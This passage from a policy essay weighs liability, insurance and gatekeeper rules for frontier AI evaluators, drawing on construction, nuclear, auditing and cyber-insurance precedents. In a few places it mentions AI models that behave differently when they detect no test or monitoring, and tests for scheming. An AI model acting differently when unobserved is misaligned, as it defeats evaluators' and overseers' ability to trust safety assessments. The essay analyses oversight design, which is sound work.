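Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' advertising and filings rather than signed policies. A companion study matched the threats with 3,054 reported AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the researchers found no recorded incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent incident. Drift may go unreported, but the pattern also suggests that insurers start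 with failures they know how to measure.

Frontier developers have trouble buying enough insurance even for ordinary lawsuits. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in coverage, and Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

### Letting the insurer choose the evaluator

Weil would respond to this shortage by having the government require each frontier developer to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. The developer would remain fully liable for harm it caused. The insurer would have to assess the developer's risk, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator. Either way, the evaluator would answer to a company that loses money if the assessment understates the risk.

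The insurer would set the premium from what it could observe, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the developer had released its models. It would charge more where the evidence was unclear, so a developer could save money by making its systems easier to inspect. The insurer would also have a reason to keep monitoring the models and to insist on repairs, because its money would be at risk all year. Officials would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but would not have to judge the models.

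Weil does not expect premiums to reflect the most extreme risks. He would have insurers disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he would keep direct public oversight of the dangers that premiums miss.

This arrangement would solve a problem that troubles METR and Apollo, since an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that restricted its evaluator's access. Developers could still shop around, however, because they would choose the insurer. An insurer that never expected to pay for a catastrophe could charge little and ask few questions. Preventing this would depend heavily on the solvency rules and the minimum cover. Officials might also need more AI expertise than Weil suggests, since whether the minimum should be $1 billion or $50 billion depends on how dangerous the systems are.

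CSIS wants governments to license independent verifiers so that insurers can see what they are covering. Weil objects to letting developers hire those verifiers, but the two proposals would be compatible if insurers hired them instead. He thinks an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could link the two.

### Fire, cars and nuclear reactors

Weil thinks the history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which supporters of licensed verifiers often cite, is a better argument for insurance. UL's safety mark appears on billions of products. By his account, it began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but they still want serious testing because the people a faulty product would hurt are usually their customers. An AI system can also harm strangers who are not its customers and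 so have no such influence.

CSIS describes a close parallel in the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurers founded in 1896 and whose model codes most state and local governments adopt. Fire was a good risk to learn from, though, because buildings burned often enough for insurers to find out fairly quickly which wiring was dangerous.

His second example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to run crash tests. CSIS confirms the funding and reports that Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, while insurers founded the institute in 1959. Compulsory cover therefore did not produce good testing on its own, or at least not soon. The institute rates cars, but car owners are the ones who must buy insurance, so carmakers feel the effect mainly through their customers. Under the AI proposal, the developer would buy the cover itself,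 which should make the pressure more direct.

The nuclear example needs the most qualification. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led insurers to form pools that covered reactors before any insured reactor had melted down, and Weil takes this as proof that insurers can price a new danger. But *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act also capped liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims could count on quick payment, but only up to the cap. The precedent therefore combines compulsory cover with a cap on liability, and Weil does not want such a cap for AI developers.

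*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that after a boiler exploded at a brewery in Germany in 1865, entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜV inspection organisations. TÜV Rheinland comes from that tradition, though PIP hired it to certify, not to insure.

### Little loss data and fast-changing models

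One objection is that nobody has the claims records insurers normally use to set prices. Leung and colleagues found no published loss data for any of the AI products they studied, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling liability cover for less than two years.

Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and cyberattacks before they had much data, and that they need only a price they are willing to offer. Armilla's chief executive told a Reuters reporter that testing a model can replace years of claims data (*Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, by Thaler (2025)). That is believable for a loan model, because a few thousand test cases give a decent estimate of its error rate. Testing can't give a similar estimate for a one-in-10,000 disaster that depends on an attacker's skill or on how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring. An insurer could still set a price,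 but a developer could hardly tell whether a high premium reflected real danger or just the insurer's caution.

Models also change much faster than buildings. Weil answers that liability policies normally last only a year and that the policy he proposes would cover the developer's whole business. A large training run or the release of a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, would trigger a new assessment. This seems workable if the developer has to report such events in advance, since otherwise the insurer could be covering a risk it had not assessed.

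### What cyber insurance suggests

Insurers can also protect themselves without making anyone safer, by raising prices or excluding the risks that worry them. Cyber insurance is the most relevant test. CSIS credits insurers with influencing companies' security practices while Congress was slow to act. But it also concludes that the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed the means to verify customers' security, so they did more to price the risk than to control it. These findings could both be true if insurers asked for precautions but seldom checked whether customers took them.

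Leung and colleagues point to research on this market by Romanosky and colleagues, who studied prices and claims, and by Talesh, who examined how insurers turned contested risks into standards for their customers. This work helps explain how insurers influence companies, but insurers can influence companies without reducing successful attacks. To measure whether they reduce attacks, researchers would need to compare breaches at similar companies with and without insurers that imposed and checked security controls. Simply comparing insured and uninsured companies would be misleading, since companies that expect attacks are more likely to buy cover.

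In French construction, builders' insurance records often did not show the damage caused by their bad work. AI insurers may be starting from a better position. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry body, reports that some of them inspect a customer's AI systems before offering cover, much as a technical auditor would.

### Many claims from one failure

The hardest objection is that the insurer might go bankrupt too. An ordinary insurer survives because its customers rarely have accidents at the same time, but many AI products depend on the same few foundation models, so a flaw in one model could lead to many claims at once.

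Suppose an insurer sells $5 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies, and each company has a 1 percent chance of a full claim in any year. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about $50 million a year and rarely more than $100 million. If all 1,000 companies' products share a model and fail only when it does, the average is still $50 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 billion in a year when the model fails. Few insurers would keep $5 billion ready in return for premiums of perhaps $60 million. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covered this kind of shared failure across the customers of many insurers.

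Weil accepts that private insurance can't cover the largest catastrophes, and compares them to the estimated $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States. He suggests making every frontier developer pay a share when one of them causes a disaster, as US nuclear operators must after a reactor accident. That would give developers a reason to care about their rivals' safety. The government could cover some of the losses beyond that, as it does for terrorism, where total payouts are capped at $100 billion a year. Courts could also award punitive damages against a developer that almost caused a catastrophe.

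He also argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as better containment and closer monitoring of AI agents, would make the worst losses less likely. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, because it did limited damage but exposed weaknesses that could matter in a far more serious accident. The argument is weaker for dangers that don't cause smaller losses first. A model able to help with a biological weapon might lead to no claims for years, and its developer's insurer would have to rely on the same uncertain tests as everyone else.

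## Where the construction comparison holds and where it fails

An insurer that tests an AI system loses its own money if the test misses something, at least up to the policy limit. Few other checkers are in that position. These are the main cases in which a defect got past a checker:

| Checker and case | Who hired it | Who paid it | What it could lose | Who was harmed | Who paid for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
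| Consultant, Big Dig ceiling | State | State | About $150 million from 2001, more for gross negligence | A passenger, her family, the state | Consultant, epoxy supplier, others |
| Gilbane, Worcester hospital | State | State | Costs above its guaranteed price | Electrical subcontractor | Court left this open |
| Converse, Harmon tower | Owner | Owner | Damages, county approval | Owner | Owner, insurers, building firms |
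| Louis Berger, Florida footbridge | Designer | Designer, with the builder covering the cost | Damages | Six people killed, ten injured | Insurers and more than 20 companies |
| Auditors, Gujarat, ordinary system | Plant | Plant | Licence | People exposed to pollution | No payment reported |
| Auditors, Gujarat, reformed system | Researchers | Common pool | Up to 17,500 rupees per audit, licence | People exposed to pollution | No payment reported |
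| SOCOTEC, Paris concrete defect | Owner | Owner | The whole repair bill | Owner | SOCOTEC and its insurer |
| TÜV Rheinland, PIP implants | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Damages, depending on the country | Patients | TÜV Rheinland in France, but not in Schmitt's German case |
| METR, Hugging Face attack | OpenAI, by giving access | Donors | Reputation, access | Hugging Face | Not known |

The last row describes a gap in what METR had agreed to check, not a mistake by METR.

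The amount a checker paid often depended less on its share of the blame than on whether others at fault could pay. SOCOTEC and TÜV Rheinland both faced claims after the firms most at fault had gone bankrupt. The Big Dig consultant settled under threat of prosecution.

Firms chose their own checkers in both Florida and Gujarat. This probably contributed to the failures in Gujarat, where false reports fell by 80 percent under a reform that ended the practice. But the Harmon's owner hired Converse itself, stood to lose the building and still received 62 false reports. The Gujarat reform also worked with the smallest financial penalty in the table. Most of these cases became known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often each arrangement succeeds.

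### Why $20 million is not enough

Suppose an AI system has a 5 percent chance of a serious defect. An evaluator doing ordinary work would miss the defect 10 percent of the time, and another $300,000 of work would cut that to 4 percent. If every missed defect causes an accident, the extra work reduces the chance of an accident from 0.5 percent to 0.2 percent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

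If the evaluator must pay whenever it misses a defect, the extra work saves it an average of 0.3 percent of the most it could lose. The work costs $300,000, so it saves the evaluator money only if the evaluator could lose more than $100 million. An evaluator with $20 million in assets would save an average of $60,000, so doing the work would leave it $240,000 worse off. If the accident would cost $10 billion, the same work is worth $30 million to society.

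Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, gives the general rule, which is that people take too little care when they lack the wealth to pay for the harm. He also reports an argument by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that a negligence rule works better on such people than strict liability does. Under strict liability, the evaluator in the example pays for some accidents even after doing the extra work. If courts treated that work as the required standard, doing it would remove the evaluator's whole expected payment of $100,000. The threshold would then fall from $100 million to $60 million, which is still three times what this evaluator owns. (It would stay at $100 million if courts charged a careless evaluator only for accidents that the extra work would have prevented.)

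Insurance and caps change the amount at stake:

| Arrangement, under strict liability | Evaluator's average saving from the extra work |
|---|---|
| No insurance, $20 million in assets | $60,000 |
| Liability capped at $50 million, evaluator able to pay | $150,000 |
| $200 million liability, insured above the first $5 million, insurer can't see the extra work | $15,000 |
| Same insurance, insurer lowers the premium for the extra work | $600,000 |

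Insurance can therefore make an evaluator less careful. It helps only if the insurer can tell good work from bad and charges accordingly. The evaluator would also have little reason to buy it voluntarily, because a fair premium without the extra work would be nearly $1 million, while an uninsured evaluator expects to lose only $100,000.

Sharing liability gives an evaluator with few assets little extra incentive to find defects. Its 10 percent share of a $10 billion loss would be $1 billion, but it could still pay only $20 million. The effect on the developer matters more. If the developer could pay the other $9 billion, the extra evaluation work would reduce its expected liability by $27 million, so it should be willing to add $300,000 to the evaluation budget. A liability shield would remove that incentive.

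Evaluators might also share liability with one another. Tuch (2010) points out in *Multiple Gatekeepers* that theorists had usually imagined one checker per transaction, when in practice several depend on each other. If four evaluators split a $100 million liability equally, one that did the extra work alone would spend $300,000 to save itself $75,000, so each might reasonably leave the work to the others.

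### Gatekeepers without a gate

Lawyers use the term "gatekeeper" for a private party whose approval or cooperation a firm needs, such as an auditor or the underwriter of a share issue. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Kraakman asked when the law should punish people who could have prevented misconduct but neither committed it nor gained most from it. A gatekeeper's main power is to refuse its services. In his later survey, Kraakman notes that refusal works against deliberate wrongdoing only if the client can't easily find a more accommodating gatekeeper.

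By this standard, AI evaluators are hardly gatekeepers, because a developer can usually release a model without their approval. Even the FRONTIER Act wouldn't change that. Liability could make an evaluator search harder and report more clearly, but it couldn't make the developer act on the findings. It would be harsh to make an evaluator pay for an accident it had predicted.

Liability also raises fees. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warns that higher fees may drive away only the law-abiding clients. Suppose half of all developers have a 1 percent chance of a serious defect and the other half a 9 percent chance. An evaluator that can't tell the two groups apart would charge both for the average risk of 5 percent, so the safer developers would pay five times the liability charge that their own risk justifies. If evaluation is voluntary, they may go without it, while the riskier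 developers pay less than their risk justifies. Hamdani also expects liability to make gatekeepers monitor their clients more closely, so the overall effect is uncertain. There are so few frontier developers that evaluators may know them well enough to charge different fees.

Until about 2000, many scholars thought that reputation would keep gatekeepers honest. The law professors John Coffee and Frank Partnoy disagreed, and each proposed strict liability with a different limit. Coffee wanted to cap a gatekeeper's liability at a multiple, such as ten, of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, preferred a percentage of whatever the client had to pay. Under his original proposal, the gatekeeper would publish its percentage, and the law might set a minimum of 1 to 5 percent.

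For an evaluator that earned $2 million from a developer, Coffee's cap would be $20 million, whether the accident cost $50 million or $10 billion. One percent of the damages would be $500,000 for the smaller accident and $100 million for the larger, which is the threshold in the example. Partnoy objected that a revenue cap leads to too much care over small harms and too little over large ones. His objection seems right, and the weakness is serious for AI, where the largest harms matter most.

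Coffee feared that making gatekeepers liable for a percentage of damages would bankrupt them. Partnoy answered that settlements in US securities class actions averaged only about $15 million to $25 million, close to ten times a typical audit fee of $1.3 million. There is no comparable settlement record for AI accidents, and 1 percent of a $10 billion loss would be $100 million, five times the assets of the evaluator in the example. A percentage rule for AI would therefore need to be backed by compulsory insurance.

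### Langenbucher's case against strict liability

Langenbucher finds the financial auditing model a poor fit for AI. Financial auditors apply terms such as "material", whose meaning is largely settled. AI evaluators have to apply terms such as "fairness" and "explainability", which experts still dispute, under laws that are new and often vague. Their work also involves more prediction, and the benchmarks for judging it may appear only later, so an evaluator could owe damages for work that met the standards at the time.

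This uncertainty makes lawsuits costly and insurance expensive. Strict liability is supposed to fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but an evaluator that sees only part of a system is seldom that party. Langenbucher also expects the public to read a certificate as approval of the whole product, even when the evaluator examined only one question, such as bias. Cautious evaluators may respond to the risk by recommending more precautions than are worthwhile.

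She notes that neither the United States after the Enron accounting scandal nor Germany after the collapse of Wirecard made auditors strictly liable to investors. Both relied mainly on structural reform, although Germany also raised the caps on auditors' liability to the companies they audit. For AI, she would combine published testing methods with a short certificate or score for each client's system. A specialised board committee or internal team could help the checker and the company's directors understand each other. She accepts that publishing methods could take away a checker's commercial advantage and lock in standards too early.

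The best reply to the objection about vague standards is that they may be an even better argument against negligence than against strict liability. In a negligence case, a court would have to decide what a competent AI evaluation includes. Under strict liability, it would ask only whether the system had a defect that the evaluator had cleared. Economists favour strict liability partly because it spares courts from deciding what careful conduct would have been, and Partnoy used this argument for auditors. The reply works better for some frontier hazards than for the hiring and lending systems in many of Langenbucher's examples, because a court could probably tell whether a model had broken into another company but might not know whether a model is fair.

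Her point about limited access is strong today but would weaken if the law gave evaluators a right to see the developer's records. Eckstein and Shapira (2024) argue that companies should get lenient treatment for relying on outside experts only if those experts face a meaningful threat of liability, or at least transparency. California and Connecticut offer this kind of credit by letting a developer show a jury its audit or verification, but they don't settle what the verifier owes.

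The reply doesn't solve the problem that damages can far exceed what an evaluator can pay. An evaluator with $20 million that was strictly liable for a $10 billion accident would pay the $20 million and close. Langenbucher therefore seems right to reject full strict liability. But when a developer gains a legal advantage from an evaluator's approval, there is a good case for exposing the evaluator to a limited loss.

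### Side effects of putting evaluators at risk

Gatekeepers may work harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, which *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) lists among the well-known flaws of gatekeeper liability. One way to escape liability is to promise less. Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, complains that law firms spend countless hours investigating a share issue and then give extraordinarily narrow opinions. Similarly, an AI evaluator might certify only that one version of a model failed 40 named tasks on 3 May. That could be true but of little use to anyone who wants to know whether the model is dangerous.

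Evaluators might also refuse systems that are likely to have defects. Under strict liability, the evaluator in the example expects to lose $100,000 on a system with a 5 percent chance of a defect and $1 million on one with a 50 percent chance. It could charge ten times as much to cover the risk of the second system, or decline the job. The developer of the riskier system might then hire an evaluator with almost no assets, which could charge less because it had less to lose. Random assignment would prevent this only if evaluators had to accept the systems assigned to them.

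Evaluators may also write too many warnings, as French inspectors have reason to do. Requiring evaluators to rank warnings by severity would help, though they would still be tempted to put everything near the top.

The most dangerous side effect is that liability can discourage an evaluator from reporting defects it finds after giving its approval. Suppose an evaluator clears a model in March and discovers in June that a faulty script had hidden a dangerous ability. If the evaluator would have to pay for an accident, it has a reason to report the error, because doing so might prevent one. But if an accident had already happened, the report would also help victims prove their case. Kraakman describes the same conflict inside companies, which may monitor their staff less under strict liability, or withhold evidence, because what they find can be used against them.

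The law could reduce this motive by lowering damages for an evaluator that promptly reports its own mistake and removing any cap on damages for one that conceals it. Kraakman mentions similar combinations, such as pairing strict liability for environmental damage with legal protection for a company's own environmental audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established practices, designed to avoid a gap in liability. That rules out an immunity as broad as the one in the FRONTIER Act.

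### Which differences a rule could repair

The easiest difference to fix is the developer's control over access. An owner who stops an agency manager from inspecting an open wall mostly harms itself, but a developer may gain by stopping an evaluator from finding problems. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. A legal right of access, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would fix much of this, but an evaluator still wouldn't know whether it had seen everything. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

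The law could also help victims who have no contract with the evaluator. Construction is less different here than it first appears, since the people hurt in Boston and Miami had no contracts with the checkers either, and their families still received money. The harder cases involve purely financial losses, like those of the steel subcontractors whose claim the Nevada court blocked. Legislators could create a right to sue and require insurance that explicitly covers such claims. The EU's AI Act requires the private bodies it approves as certifiers to carry insurance, but Langenbucher thinks this probably covers claims by their clients rather than by the public.

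Because the developer is both owner and builder, its evaluator serves people who didn't hire it. Company auditors have the same problem. Coffee (2019), in *Why Do Auditors Fail?*, observes that they serve investors but work for managers, who may prefer a deferential, perfunctory audit. Auditors then compete by cutting costs, much as Louis Berger did in Florida. Coffee would have the regulator grade auditors publicly on a curve and let holders of perhaps 10 percent of the shares propose a replacement. The public exposed to AI's dangers has no such shareholder rights, so someone else would have to choose the evaluator for it. Keeping the developer fully liable would help too, but only up to the amount it can pay.

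A negligence rule could partly make up for the lack of an agreed specification of "safe", because US courts don't always need a written code to decide whether someone was careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Similarly, a court could fault an evaluator for skipping a cheap and well-known test. It would struggle with a new test for scheming, because nobody can yet say how much harm the test would prevent. Regulators can specify what work an evaluator must do long before they can specify what makes a model safe.

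Models also change after an evaluator has reviewed them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. As a practical fix, they recommend that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when those no longer hold.

No legal rule can make a model behave the same way in a test as in ordinary use. A law could give evaluators access to records of ordinary use and to the model's internal workings, which should make any difference easier to notice. Even so, an evaluator would be unwise to guarantee how a model behaves when it does not detect a test.

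Liability rules are least effective against losses that have no upper limit, unlike the cost of repairing a building. Kierans and colleagues point out that capping liability doesn't reduce the danger. A government could guarantee some compensation, but no payment would make up for the worst accidents. For such losses, the law has to require precautions directly or stop the work, rather than rely on the fear of having to pay.

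### An assigned adviser, a capped liability or an insurer's evaluator

Three designs still look workable. In one, developers pay into a pool and an independent body assigns an adviser, as in Gujarat. The fee would include the $300,000 for the extra work, so the adviser would be tempted to keep the money and skip the work. If the body repeated 20 percent of evaluations and always caught skipped work, a penalty of just over $1.5 million would deter it. If the repeat checks caught only half of it, the penalty would have to double. Both amounts are far below $100 million because the adviser would be penalized for poor work rather than for a rare accident.

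The body needs money, and it also needs to keep secret which evaluations it will check. Coffee reports that US prosecutors charged several executives of the accounting firm KPMG over an alleged scheme to bribe officials for advance information about which audits the regulator would inspect. A pool also pays victims nothing, and repeat checks provide no way to punish an evaluator for failing to think of a new test.

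Capped liability for negligence gives victims a claim and evaluators a reason to keep good records. To justify the extra work in the example, the cap would have to be at least $60 million to $100 million, and evaluators would need matching insurance because few could pay that much without it. The law would also have to bar developers from promising to cover their evaluators' damages. Partnoy argues that such promises are why investment banks rarely paid for the frauds they missed.

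US auditors already face negligence claims, and Coffee gives examples of what these can cost. In 2018 a court ordered the accounting firm PwC to pay $625.3 million for failing to detect a $2.3 billion fraud at an Alabama bank. That year PwC also put $50 million towards a settlement over the oil company Petrobras to avoid an appeal, even though a judge had already dismissed the case against it. So an auditor's liability can be large without closely matching its fault, and a young evaluation firm might not survive one bad case.

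In the remaining design, which Weil's proposal would allow, the developer's insurer hires the evaluator. With $1 billion of cover, the extra work would save the insurer $3 million on average, so the insurer should be willing to pay for it. It would not pay at the limits now on sale, because the work would save it only $15,000 under Armilla's $5 million limit for one model and $150,000 under AIUC's $50 million limit. This design therefore depends on a high compulsory minimum of cover and on an insurer that can pay when many claims arrive at once.

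An insurer would also care little about the part of a loss above its limit, or about a danger it never expected to lead to a claim. A pool could pay for tests of those dangers anyway, since its budget need not depend on expected losses. The two approaches would work together fairly easily if insurers used the pool's findings to set premiums and hired their own evaluators for more ordinary risks. Negligence claims could then be a last resort against evaluators who had plainly not done the work.
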